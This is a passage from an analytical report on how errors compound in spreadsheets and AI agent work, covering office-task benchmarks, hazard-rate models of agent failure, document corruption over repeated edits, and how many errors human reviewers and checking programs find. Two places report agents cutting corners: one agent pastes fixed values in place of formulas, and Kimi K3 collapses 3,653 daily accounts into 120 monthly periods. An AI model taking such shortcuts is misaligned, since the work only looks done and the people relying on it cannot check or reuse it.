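| Complete work with one wrong value | Barely lowers the cell score but fails the task | Loses the points for the criteria affected | Fails the task if an answer is wrong as a result | Fails if a criterion covers the value |
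| A correct but incomplete list | Counts each missing cell as wrong and fails the task | Fails the criterion on completing the task | Fails the task if an answer is missing | Fails if a criterion requires the full list |

In one *MBABench* task, an agent had to simulate trading over more than 1,000 rows. It calculated the results outside Excel and pasted them in as fixed numbers. The numbers were correct, so the workbook would have passed a comparison of values, but the judge failed it because nobody could follow or update the calculation. Whether that is too strict depends on whether the user will reuse the workbook, which a benchmark's instructions should make clear, as the house standards do.

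Comparing cells can penalize a valid layout. Suppose an agent builds the wall workbook with brick in column B and lava rock in column C, the reverse of the reference workbook. The comparison would mark four of the six results wrong, although all six are where the labels say they are. The two labour costs would match because they are the same for both materials. *SpreadsheetBench 2* avoids most such cases by supplying the layout and telling agents not to alter filled cells, so it cannot test whether an agent can design a workbook. It acknowledges that exact matching may undercount equivalent solutions.

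A judge can be more flexible. Yen and colleagues give the example of three worksheets that calculate the same net income. One starts with total revenue and subtracts costs, another starts with the profit on each unit, and the last presents the same figures in a confusing order. The judge should accept the first two and reject the last. No simple rule about cell addresses could make that distinction, but making it requires a judgment about good practice, and the Tuck auditors could not agree on such judgments. The house standards in *MBABench-2.0* reduce the problem by settling many of these questions before the agent starts.

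Neither of the two scores in *SpreadsheetBench 2* shows whether a wrong cell was a minor detail or the main result. Poeltl and colleagues decide in advance which results matter by attaching questions to them. But the questions also cover intermediate results, and a mistake in one of these fails the task just as a wrong company valuation does. The grader accepts harmless differences, such as rounding at the required precision or costs with the opposite sign, but not thousands in place of millions.

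All six leases in Muse Spark's answer qualified, so a judge that checked only those entries would have found no errors. The criteria revealed the three missing leases because an expert had already listed all nine. But if the expert had overlooked a tenth, an agent that found it would have failed for including an extra lease. Three rounds of review make such mistakes less likely.

### Why the top agents score 98% on other office tasks

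*Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested agents on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents saw only screenshots and worked with clicks and keystrokes. A program then checked the saved files item by item and gave partial credit. In December 2026, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%.

Some of the same models produced both this result and the low scores above, so better models cannot explain the gap. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 98% here. But Claude Opus 5.5 scored 30.3% on *GDP.xlsx*, and no agent, including those built on GPT-6 Astra, passed more than 16% of the tasks in *MBABench-2.0*.

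Partial credit explains very little of the high score either. Claude Opus 5.5 lost points on only two tasks, both of which required following a drawn line. It got full marks on the other 50, so it would have scored at least 96% even if every task had been graded all or nothing.

The selection of tasks matters much more. For *GDP.xlsx*, each expert started from a kind of work at which AI models had already failed. The benchmark is therefore useful for tracking progress on known weaknesses, but the 38.3% doesn't estimate how often an agent would answer an ordinary request correctly. Artificial Analysis's tasks, by contrast, had become too easy to separate the top models. It considered several ways to make them harder, including changing a task until a model failed, but found that none produced fair tasks that distinguished the top models by their use of the browser. Its 98% mainly shows that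 agents can operate Office when they have a short brief and the necessary files. Many errors in *MBABench-2.0* arose earlier, when agents misunderstood what a financial model had to do.

Larger workbooks are not always harder for agents. In *SpreadsheetBench 2*, the financial models required about 18 times as many changes as the templates. Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 did much worse on the financial models, but three of the eight AI models got a slightly larger share of them entirely right than of the templates. The two groups also require different kinds of work, so the effect of size is hard to isolate. The median workbook in *GDP.xlsx* has only four worksheets, yet most agents failed most of the tasks. A very large task can still lead an agent to take a shortcut. On a task covering 3,653 days, Kimi K3 replaced the daily accounts with 120 monthly periods.

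What the grader checks has a large effect on scores. On *MBABench-2.0*, the most accurate agent got all the numbers right in 59% of the medium and harder tasks, and agents did better on the easy ones. When the workbook also had to meet the criteria for being usable, the best pass rate fell to 16%. Artificial Analysis illustrates its method with an example that has a much simpler standard. The task is to fill in the June total in a small table of supplies. The agent types 200 into the cell, and the grader checks that the cell shows 200 and that the other cells are unchanged. A typed answer like this would fail on *MBABench-2.0*, because the workbook should calculate the total from the three amounts above it.

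The harness also affects the scores, but not always in the same way. When Artificial Analysis gave the top models code tools instead of a browser, they scored 2 to 3 percentage points higher. The cost changed much more, with an attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 falling from $2.90 in the browser to $0.94 with code. The models had few points left to gain, so this test could not have shown a large benefit to scores. In *SpreadsheetBench 2*, GLM-5 got 15.45% of a sample of 50 tasks right in the benchmark's own harness and 8.66% in two general coding tools. The difference is about three tasks and could be due to chance.

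*MBABench-2.0* provides better evidence because it tested several models in up to four harnesses on all 101 tasks. A model's pass rate varied greatly with the harness, but the share of tasks with correct numbers was similar across the commercial products. The Excel add-ins left out explanatory notes, sources for assumptions and names for important inputs more often than the same models did in a web interface. Yen and colleagues had earlier found that Excel add-ins from Anthropic and OpenAI tended to type in correct values instead of writing formulas. The harness seems to affect whether someone else can check and reuse a workbook more than whether its answers are right, so a benchmark that compares only values would miss most of the difference between harnesses.

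## How small error rates add up across cells, worksheets and steps

In the financial models in *SpreadsheetBench 2*, as in audits of people's spreadsheets, most cells were right but most workbooks contained an error. A short formula explains part of this gap, but it assumes that errors occur independently, which is often untrue in large workbooks.

### The compounding formula

The lava rock bid in the wall workbook depends on three formulas, for the material cost, the labour cost and the bid itself. Suppose the builder has a 1% chance of getting each formula wrong, whatever happens with the other two. The chance of getting all three right is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or 97%, so the chance of at least one error is 3%. With n formulas and an error rate of e, the chance of at least one error is:

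E = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

*Complexity Metrics for Spreadsheet Models* (2008) calls E the bottom-line error rate, on the assumption that one wrong formula makes everything calculated from it wrong. That is slightly too pessimistic, because two errors can cancel out, and a benefits rate typed directly into a formula leaves the bid correct until the rate changes.

| Error rate per formula | Chance of an error in 25 formulas | Chance of an error in 100 formulas |
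|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 1% | 22% | 63% |
| 2% | 40% | 87% |
| 5% | 72% | 99% |

Panko plots the same relationship for 25 and 100 cells and argues that even error rates ten times lower than people's usual 1% to 5% would leave a risk that no company should accept. He adds that the 100 cells need not form one long chain and could be 25 chains of four cells each. With a 1% error rate per cell, someone who needs the result of only one of those chains faces a 3.9% chance that it is wrong, while the chance that at least one of the 25 results is wrong is 63%.

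The choice of what to count as n matters as much as the error rate. *Correctness is not enough* (2008) applies the formula to a sample of working spreadsheets that had between 3,000 and 150,000 formula cells but only 35 to 350 unique formulas, because most cells were copies. At an error rate of 1%, 35 unique formulas have a 30% chance of containing at least one error, and 350 have a 97% chance. Counting all 3,000 formula cells in the smallest spreadsheet separately would make an error practically certain. The paper acknowledges that it was difficult to check its predictions by finding out which spreadsheets contained errors.

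Large workbooks often consist of worksheets that feed one another. Suppose a workbook has three linked worksheets with 40 root formulas each, and the last worksheet calculates the final figure from all 120 formulas. The next table shows how the risk grows at an error rate of 1%, with and without a reviewer who checks every worksheet. The reviewer finds 60% of the errors, the average detection rate that Panko reports for inspection experiments. If the builder corrects these errors without making new ones, the error rate falls from 1% to 0.4%.

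| Worksheets completed | Root formulas | Chance of an error without checks | Chance of an error with a 60% effective check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 33% | 15% |
| 2 | 80 | 55% | 27% |
| 3 | 120 | 70% | 38% |

The checks remove more than half of the errors, but a set of three checked worksheets is still more likely to contain an error than one unchecked worksheet. To have a 95% chance of getting all 120 formulas right without checks, the builder would have to average no more than about one error per 2,300 formulas.

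### Testing whether errors are independent

Panko correctly concludes that his curves are consistent with the results from 85 intensively inspected workbooks, 94% of which had errors. But a share so close to 100% fits many combinations of error rate and number of formulas. About 94% of workbooks would contain an error if each had 100 formulas with an error rate of 2.8%, or 1,000 formulas with a rate of 0.28%.

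The development experiments allow a better test, because everyone in each experiment built the same spreadsheet and the researchers knew both the cell error rate and the share of spreadsheets with errors. If errors are independent, the formula should give that share from the cell error rate. The table applies the formula to Panko's first Wall experiment, whose model solution has 25 cells, and to Panko and Halverson's first income experiment, whose model solution has 42.

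| Experiment | Cell error rate | Spreadsheets with errors, predicted | Spreadsheets with errors, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, 72 people alone | 1.67% | 34% | 38% |
| Income, 42 people alone | 5.6% | 91% | 79% |
| Income, 23 pairs | 3.8% | 80% | 78% |
| Income, 11 groups of four | 1.9% | 55% | 64% |

The predictions are fairly close. They are furthest off for people who worked alone on the income projection, where about nine produced a spreadsheet without errors and the formula predicts about four. This suggests that some participants were more careful or skilled than others, so the errors were concentrated in fewer spreadsheets.

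The number of errors varies much more among working spreadsheets than among these small exercises. In the Tuck audit, Powell and colleagues found 281 mistakes that produced wrong results in 50 workbooks, an average of 5.6 per workbook. If each mistake had been equally likely to occur in any workbook, about 0.4% of the workbooks, or 0.2 of the 50, would have had none, but seven had none.

Much of this difference could be due to size. The audit found about one such mistake per 1,000 formulas, and half of the workbooks had 1,294 formulas or fewer. At that rate, a workbook with 1,294 formulas would average 1.3 mistakes and have a 26% chance of having none, and smaller workbooks would have a better chance. The smaller half of the sample should therefore include at least six or seven workbooks without mistakes, even if every formula had the same independent risk of error. The seven clean workbooks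 are thus weak evidence that some developers or tasks were less prone to error than others.

Unlike the mistakes, the wrong cells were clearly not independent, because the 281 mistakes affected 2,353 cells, or about eight each. Applying the formula to all 1,294 cells of the median workbook, with the audit's cell error rate of 0.87%, would put the chance of an error-free workbook at about one in 80,000 instead of 26%. The formula should therefore use counts of mistakes and root formulas instead of cells.

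*SpreadsheetBench 2* provides stronger evidence that errors cluster. Its templates require changes to an average of 66 cells, and Claude Opus 4.6 got 92% of these cells right. If each cell had an independent 92% chance of being right, the agent would get a template of average size entirely right only 0.4% of the time. It got 51 of the 97 templates right, or 53%.

Differences in task size are unlikely to explain this result, especially for the financial models. These require changes to an average of 1,165 cells, and Claude Opus 4.6 got 34% of them entirely right with a cell score of 90%. If errors were independent, that cell score would produce 34% only if each financial model required changes to about ten cells. Some may be that small, but at least a third would have to be for size to explain the result.

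The two scores also cover different cells, because only task accuracy includes the cells that needed no change. An agent can make every requested change correctly and still fail by damaging one of those cells. The share of templates in which all the required changes were right must therefore be at least 53%, which strengthens the evidence of clustering.

The agent's wrong cells were only partly clustered. It passed 53% of the templates and got an average of 83% of the required cells right in the rest. With the same average accuracy, it would have passed 92% if every template had been either entirely right or entirely wrong.

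### Why errors cluster

The simplest cause is the copying of formulas. If the original formula is right, its copies probably are too, but if the original leaves out the second worker, so does every copy. Copying therefore makes a workbook more likely to be either entirely right or wrong in many places.

A wrong input also makes every result that depends on it wrong. Panko and Halverson counted such an error once, in the cell where it occurred, even if it was copied or made other cells wrong. *SpreadsheetBench 2* counts every affected cell that needed changing, so its cell score depends partly on how many cells use the wrong value.

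The share of workbooks with errors also depends on how much error rates vary between builders and tasks. Suppose 100 people each build a workbook with 100 root formulas, and their average error rate is 1%. If everyone has the same error rate, about 63 of the workbooks will contain at least one error. If half of the people never make errors and the other half have an error rate of 2%, about 43 will. The total number of errors is the same in both cases, but in the second case the errors are concentrated in fewer workbooks.

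Differences in error rate between formulas within a workbook have almost no effect on how many workbooks contain an error. If every workbook has 50 formulas that nobody gets wrong and 50 with an error rate of 2%, about 64 of the 100 workbooks will contain an error, compared with about 63 if all 100 formulas had an error rate of 1%. *Complexity Metrics for Spreadsheet Models* recommends adjusting the error rate e for each cell's complexity, because long formulas with many references are more error-prone than simple ones. This adjustment is useful for comparing a simple workbook with a complicated one, but it changes little if all the workbooks have the same mix of simple and complicated formulas.

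A developer who knows only that an agent gets 99% of formulas right can't calculate how many of its workbooks will be right, because that depends on whether the agent makes occasional errors everywhere or fails badly on certain tasks. Occasional errors call for checking every workbook, while failures on certain tasks might be avoidable if someone can recognise those tasks in advance.

### From cells to an agent's steps

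An agent can also go wrong in steps that leave no formula behind, such as choosing which worksheet to read. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines the length of a task as the number of decisions and actions it requires in sequence. Another common measure is the time a person would need, which the research organisation METR used for 170 tasks, mostly in software and related fields. For each AI model, METR estimated the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on tasks that take people 59 minutes, but 80% of the time only on tasks that take 15 minutes.

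Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, explained such results with a model much like Panko's formula. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, however far it has already come. In survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last, this chance is the hazard rate. If h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, its success rate on a task of length t is:

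S(t) = (1/2)^(t/h)

Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The model also predicts that the task length for 80% success is 32% of the length for 50% success. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the ratio in METR's estimates is 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

Ord suggested that long tasks might consist of many subtasks, all of which the agent must get right, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. People's success rate fell more slowly on long tasks than his model predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks that took an hour and a half, which implies a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. People may be better at correcting mistakes, but Ord pointed out that averaging people of different ability could produce the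 same pattern.

In February 2026, Ord changed his mind about the constant hazard rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis of METR's data that allowed the rate to change during a task. It used the Weibull distribution, which adds an exponent k:

S(t) = (1/2)^((t/h)^k)

The hazard rate is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates were below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

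This revision raises the predicted success rate on very long tasks and lowers it on short ones. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks. With a constant hazard rate, it succeeds 99% of the time on tasks of about 52 seconds. With k at 0.6, it reaches 99% only on tasks of about three seconds. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve does, but its task length for 99% success is about 20 times the Weibull figure. Ord therefore considers estimates at this level of reliability deeply uncertain, although much useful work requires it.

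### Harder tasks or rising risk

The hazard rate can fall across many tasks even if no single task becomes safer as the agent goes on. Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half a constant 10% risk. An agent would complete 63% of ten-minute tasks, 47% of twenty-minute tasks and 39% of thirty-minute tasks. Treating these figures as a single curve gives a 37% risk of failure in the first ten minutes, 25% in the next ten and 17% in the ten after that. The risk seems to fall because the successes on longer tasks come mostly from the safer kind. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

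Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved in November that the problem is general. METR's curve has the form 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where β sets how steeply success declines with task length. Zhao assumed that tasks vary in difficulty, that this variation is the same for short and long tasks, and that risk within each task follows a Weibull distribution with shape parameter k. Under these assumptions, any k equal to or greater than β can produce exactly the same curve. If β is 0.8, the risk within each task could be falling (k = 0.8), constant (k = 1) or rising (k = 2). More data of the same kind would not distinguish these cases, because their curves are identical. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant risk but different difficulties, the standard analysis wrongly gave a k of 0.53.

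Running each task several times helps show whether tasks differ in difficulty. They probably do if an agent succeeds nearly every time on some tasks and fails repeatedly on others. But using these runs to measure how risk changes within a task also requires assuming that the first part of a long task is as easy as the same work given on its own. Zhao proved that results recorded only at the end of tasks cannot show whether this is true except in special cases, such as when agents succeed more often on longer tasks.

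Zhao tested the assumption with a task that resembles a column of spreadsheet formulas. The model received a starting number and two lists of coefficients. At each step, it had to multiply the previous result by a number from one list and add a number from the other. Each problem came in a 24-step version and a 48-step version with the same first 24 steps. Qwen3-8B, an open model, attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) of the short version and 573 of 800 runs (72%) of the long one.

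Three further experiments with new problems gave the same result. The success rate on the shared steps fell by 10 to 14 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and by 32 points for a second open model, gpt-oss-20b, which Zhao tested at 48 and 96 steps. The longer lists of coefficients seem to have caused most of the decline for Qwen3-8B and about half of it for gpt-oss-20b. For Qwen3-8B, the lists added only 144 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes).

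The results also show that risk can rise within a single task. If both halves of the long version had been equally risky, Qwen3-8B's chance of completing both would have been the square of its chance of completing the first. In the first experiment, its actual success rate was 50 percentage points lower.

Panko's formula overestimates failures when errors cluster, but these experiments show how it can also underestimate them. In the first experiment, doubling the number of steps raised the average per-step error rate on the first 24 steps from about 0.6% to 1.4%. A developer who measured e on short tasks and put a larger n into the formula would have predicted too few failures. The experiments cover only one artificial task and two fairly small models without tools, so the size of the effect may be very different for an agent building a workbook.

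Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task. The error rate returned to about the level of the short version. Checking each worksheet before an agent builds the next one removes errors, and it may also help by giving the agent confirmed figures to start afresh from. But this second benefit depends on the figures being right, and a check that misses 40% of the errors can't guarantee that.

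Zhao also reanalysed METR's repeated runs and found no evidence that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. For the five most capable AI models in the older of two data releases, the results suggest that it rises. But both findings depend on the assumption that did not hold in the experiments. A spreadsheet benchmark could test that assumption by giving an agent one worksheet as a complete task and the same worksheet as the first of three. Comparing the agent's results on that worksheet would show whether it does the same work less reliably when the task is longer.

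### Repeated edits to the same document

Office workers often ask for a series of changes to one file, so an early error can survive many later edits. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, April 2026) measured this damage with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark containing real text documents from 52 fields, including accounting, programming and music notation.

The benchmark needs no reference solutions because every edit can be reversed. In one case, the model splits a charity's accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would restore the original ledger. After each such round trip, a program compares the document's contents with the original, ignoring harmless differences such as 200 grams written as 0.2 kilograms. The main experiment consisted of ten round trips, or 20 edits.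 The model handled each edit in a new session, starting from the document the previous edit produced.

All 19 models damaged the documents. On average, they lost about half of the content over 20 edits, and the three best models lost about a quarter. The table compares those three models' results with what would have happened if every round trip had been as harmful as the first.

| Model | Content preserved after 2 edits | After 20 edits | After 20 edits if losses had continued at the initial rate |
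|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 56% |

When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 edits, the losses slowed but did not stop. GPT-5.4 preserved just under 60% of the content. It would have preserved 5% if it had kept losing content at its initial rate.

A few critical failures, meaning round trips that lowered the score by at least ten percentage points, caused about 80% of the total loss. GPT-5.4 had a critical failure in the first round trip in 14% of its runs. If every round trip had carried the same independent risk, 78% of the runs would have had a critical failure by the end, but only 55% did. The better models made small errors about as often as the others and differed mainly in having fewer critical failures and having them later.

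Differences between documents probably explain part of this pattern. Python code was the only field in which most models preserved at least 98% of the content after 20 edits, while earnings statements were among the documents they handled worse. The documents most prone to failure tend to fail early, so those still intact tend to be the safer ones. The benchmark also has only five to ten pairs of edits per document and reuses them, so models may do better on edits they repeat. The decline in critical failures alone can't separate these explanations, for the same reason that METR's curve can't show how risk changes within a task.

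Scores fell more for larger documents, and the difference grew with the number of edits. For GPT-5.4, each additional 1,000 tokens of document length reduced the score by about 0.7 percentage points after two edits and 3.6 points after 20. Irrelevant files in the same folder had a similar effect. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after two edits and 6.3 points after 20.

A benchmark that stops after one or two edits can miss large differences between models. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both preserved about 91% of the content after two edits, but after 20 edits GPT-5 preserved 48% and Kimi K2.5 64%.

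These figures do not predict how much damage a current agent would do to a workbook. Developers have released stronger models since April, and scores had already risen quickly, from 15% for GPT-4o to 72% for GPT-5.4, released 16 months later. DELEGATE-52 also leaves out edits that a short program can do, such as sorting a spreadsheet, and agents might do these more reliably by running code. But Laban and colleagues also tested four GPT models with basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code. On the benchmark's own tasks, these models scored an average of six points lower after 20 edits with the tools than without them. Even with the tools, they rewrote files themselves more often than they edited them with code, and a model that rewrites a whole ledger to change one entry can alter any of the others.

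## How many errors human reviewers find

The 60% detection rate in the calculation with three linked worksheets is an average from nine inspection experiments that Panko compiled, with more than 1,000 participants in total. The average is a poor guide to which errors a reviewer will miss, because about half of reviewers notice certain errors and almost none notice others.

### The inspection experiments

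*An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance* (Galletta, Abraham and colleagues, 1993) gave 30 certified public accountants and 30 MBA students six small spreadsheets, each with up to two planted errors. Although the errors were simple and conspicuous, participants found only about 55% of them. The accountants were better than the students at finding accounting errors. Spreadsheet experts worked faster than novices but were no better at finding errors in formulas.

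In *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection*, Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues (1996) tested whether the way a spreadsheet is presented affects how well people find errors. They asked 113 MBA students to find eight errors in a one-page spreadsheet. Four groups worked either on paper or on a screen, with or without access to the formulas. A fifth group received a printout that showed each formula in small type under its result.

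Overall, the students found about half of the errors. Those who worked on paper found more than those on a screen, but took longer. Students who could see the formulas did no better than those who saw only the numbers. Either they made little use of the formulas, or most of the errors were noticeable from the numbers alone. The special printout did not help students find errors, but it seems to have reduced false positives. A detection rate means little without a count of false positives, since a reviewer who reported every cell would find every error.

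In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) borrowed a method from software companies, whose inspectors study code alone and then meet as a team. Sixty undergraduates inspected a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three. Panko took steps to stop them from rushing. They found 63% of the errors alone and 83% in groups.

In 2006, Howe and Simkin reported a detection rate of 67%, the highest of these results for people working alone. According to Powell and colleagues, Howe and Simkin found nothing that significantly predicted how well people detected each type of error. Later researchers reused their design. The version in *How do Range Names Hinder Novice Spreadsheet Debugging Performance?* (2010) has 42 planted errors: 26 formula errors, eight data entry errors, four rule violations and four clerical or immaterial errors.

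*An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (Bishop and McDaid, 2008) used this design to observe how people search for errors. An Excel add-in recorded which cells 13 professionals and 34 accounting and finance students selected or changed, and when. People who inspected a larger share of the cells corrected more errors, so some errors probably survive because the reviewer never looks at the cell. But careful people may both inspect more cells and judge them better, so the correlation does not show that inspecting more cells would be enough to correct more errors.

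### The errors most people miss

Anderson's 2004 thesis shows how much detection rates can vary between errors. Its 65 participants, who had used spreadsheets for an average of 6.8 years, inspected a spreadsheet with planted errors in a simulated version of Excel. Anderson also ran 11 checking programs on the same spreadsheet. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* reproduces the results, and the table below shows ten of the errors.

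| Planted error | Found by people | Found by programs |
|---|---|---|
| Formula leaves out a variable | 58% | 18% |
| Operations in the wrong order | 57% | 9% |
| 25 typed instead of C25 | 55% | 36% |
| Formula adds the wrong cell | 42% | 55% |
| Formula adds instead of multiplying | 38% | 55% |
| Typing error in the data | 32% | 0% |
| Number stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| Error involving COUNTIF | 8% | 9% |
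| Error involving VLOOKUP | 6% | 9% |
| Year 2000 date problem | 2% | 36% |

On average, participants found 37% of the errors, and none found them all. Panko's summary of the study counts 14 errors and reports that three had detection rates below 10% and half had rates below 40%. The full table lists 15 errors. Seven had detection rates below 40%, including three below 10%, and the other eight had rates between 42% and 58%.

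Reviewers can miss some of the hard errors even when they look straight at the cell. A number stored as text looks like any other number, but Excel's SUM function ignores it when adding up a range. Reviewers also have to know exactly how VLOOKUP, which retrieves a value from a table, and COUNTIF, which counts the cells that meet a condition, work in order to spot the hard errors involving them. But 51% of participants found a different COUNTIF error, so the function alone doesn't determine the difficulty.

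The average detection rate across experiments depends on which errors the researchers planted. Aurigemma and Panko's *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Static Analysis Programs Versus Manual Inspection* (2014) gives an average of 63% for eight experiments, and Panko later gave 60% for nine. If each experiment counts equally, adding a single result of 37%, such as Anderson's, would explain the whole difference.

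Panko's *Thinking is Bad* estimates that people detect roughly 85% to 99% of slips and lapses, 40% to 60% of wrong formulas, and almost no modelling errors, which include omissions. Anderson's results do not fit this pattern well. The error people found most often was a variable missing from a formula, and only 55% noticed that someone had typed 25 instead of C25.

One possible reason is that some omissions leave a clue. If the labour formula in the wall workbook leaves out the number of workers, the Inputs worksheet still lists two workers, and a reviewer may notice that no formula uses that cell. If the workbook's builder never entered the number of workers, only someone who knows the contractor's requirements could notice the omission. Because some omissions are harder to find than others, a test with planted errors should report a detection rate for each error as well as for each type.

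### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose a workbook contains ten errors, and a reviewer has a 60% chance of finding each one. On average, the reviewer misses four. If a second reviewer works independently with the same chances, there is a 16% chance (40% × 40%) that both miss any given error, so together they miss 1.6 errors on average.

Now suppose that five of the errors are easy, with a 90% chance of detection, and five are hard, with a 30% chance. One reviewer still finds six errors on average, but two reviewers leave more behind:

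5 × 0.1² + 5 × 0.7² = 0.05 + 2.45 = 2.5

Almost all the remaining errors are hard ones. The next table extends both examples to more reviewers and applies the same calculation to the 15 errors in Anderson's study, using each error's detection rate.

| Independent reviewers | Errors left of 10, all with a 60% chance | Errors left of 10, half 90% and half 30% | Errors left of Anderson's 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
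| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 3.6 |

If all of Anderson's errors had been equally hard to find, five reviewers together would have missed about 1.6 of them instead of 3.6. The five errors that fewer than 20% of participants found account for 3.1 of the 3.6. Finding these errors by adding reviewers of the same kind would therefore take many people. A reviewer with different knowledge, or a program that checks whether numbers are stored as text, would probably help more.

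Panko's groups of three test this reasoning. If every error had been equally easy to find and the students had worked independently, three students who each found 63% of the errors would together have found 95% (1 − 0.37³). The groups found only 83%. The example with five easy and five hard errors also gives 83% for three reviewers, although many other mixtures would fit equally well. Panko found that groups helped most with the errors that individuals found hardest to detect, as expected, because nearly everyone had already found the easy ones.

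When the students met in groups to discuss the spreadsheet, they found no new errors. They only combined what members had already found, and one group left out an error that a member had reported. Groups that built spreadsheets together, however, made far fewer errors than people working alone. For review, a manager could get the same benefit as a group meeting by asking several people to work separately and merging their lists. A column in Communications of the ACM cites a similar result for software, from a study in which meetings were neither more nor less effective than separate inspections. It also cites estimates that one inspector finds 26% or 33% of the errors in a program. The researchers who made those estimates recommended at least two or three independent inspectors.

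Hard errors also make the earlier estimate, based on the overlap between two reviewers' lists, too low. With five easy and five hard errors, each reviewer finds six on average, and 4.5 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 6 × 6 ÷ 4.5 = 8, although there are ten. Together the reviewers find 7.5 errors on average, so they would conclude that about half an error remains, when the true average is 2.5.

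### People and checking software

Checking programs flag suspicious cells without knowing what the spreadsheet is for. In 2001, Nixon and O'Hara planted 17 errors in a version of a company's spreadsheet and tested several programs on it. SpACE, which the British tax authority used for its audits, scored 84%, and Spreadsheet Detective scored 80%. These scores are well above the average for people, but the test was generous. Nixon both planted the errors and judged most of the programs, and near successes counted as successes.

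In Anderson's study, the programs found an average of 27% of the errors, compared with 37% for people. They were still useful because they often found errors that people missed. One reviewer and one average program would miss 6.9 of the 15 errors, almost the same as the 6.7 that two reviewers would miss. This calculation assumes that a person is equally likely to miss an error whether or not the program misses it.

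The programs did much worse on errors that people had made by accident, but human reviewers found about the same share of these as of planted errors. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* used 44 spreadsheets in which students had projected income, with 97 errors in total. Other students each inspected one spreadsheet without knowing whether it contained any errors. They found 54 of the 97, or 56%.

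Five more students, who already knew where the errors were, judged whether Excel's error checker and Spreadsheet Professional had usefully flagged each one. They counted five useful flags in 970 opportunities (97 errors × 5 students × 2 programs), or about one in 200.

That rate of about 0.5% is not directly comparable with the 56% for people, because it counts every error ten times. One student reported all five useful flags, and they seem to concern five different errors, so the most generous count is five of the 97 errors, or about 5%. That is still far below the rate for people, even though the researchers had told the students to give the programs the benefit of the doubt.

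The programs failed mainly because most of the errors left no visible sign in the spreadsheet. A program can flag a cell that breaks a general rule about spreadsheets, but it cannot compare a formula with what its builder intended. Similarly, a spelling checker can flag "theb" because no such word exists, but not "them" where the writer meant "then". The study classified 84% of the students' errors as planning errors, and someone who carries out a wrong plan correctly may produce a formula that breaks no general rule.

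The errors in the wall workbook show the difference:

| Error | What a program could notice | What a reviewer would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Missing dollar signs | The brick formula refers to an empty cell | Where the wage is |
| Typed benefits rate | The formula contains the number 1.2 | That the rate is an input |
| Missing worker, never entered | Nothing | That the job needs two workers |
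| Wrong markup | Possibly the typed 0.7, but not that the method is wrong | That the 30% is a share of the cost |

A program that looked only for formulas that differ from their neighbours would not catch even the missing dollar signs, because the brick formula is a regular copy of the lava rock formula. To find that error, the program would have to check for references to empty cells.

People also detected a smaller share of planning errors (48%) than of execution errors (69%), though there were only 16 execution errors, so chance could explain the difference. People still did far better than the programs on planning errors, presumably because they could ask whether a formula made business sense.

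Planted errors can make a program look better than it is if the researcher chooses the kinds of error that programs are designed to find. Software engineers have found that people tend to plant faults that are easy to define and manage. Aurigemma and Panko recommend basing planted errors on a classification of real ones and their known frequencies, and considering how visible each error is. Neither Nixon and O'Hara nor Anderson met this standard. Both studies included few errors that required knowledge of the business to find, and few in which something the spreadsheet needed was missing.

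### Why people trust their own checking

The builder is usually the first person to check a spreadsheet, and often the only one. Teo and Tan's experiment with the Wall task suggests that builders find few of their own errors. After finishing their spreadsheets, participants changed some assumptions and worked out the new results, which gave them a second look at their formulas. Powell and colleagues report that only 13 of 70 participants corrected any errors during this exercise. The 70 are probably those who had made errors, since 42% of the 168 original participants is about 70. Participants also introduced new errors, and the total rose.

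Builders still tend to be confident, as the students in Panko's overconfidence study were. Students in his inspection experiment were also overconfident when they searched for errors alone. Panko describes an unpublished study in which developers often could not see how their spreadsheets could contain an error, because they had spent "so much time" testing them. When asked whether testing took 20% to 40% of their working time, they typically replied that this would be crazy. In a survey of 84 software projects, testing took 27% to 34% of development resources, and respondents in every case thought this was too little.

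Panko's explanation is that people notice the errors they fix but not those they miss. A builder who makes ten errors and corrects six has the same experience as one who makes only six and corrects them all, so in both cases the check seems to have worked perfectly. More checking does not remove this problem, because the builder takes each error found as further evidence that the method works.

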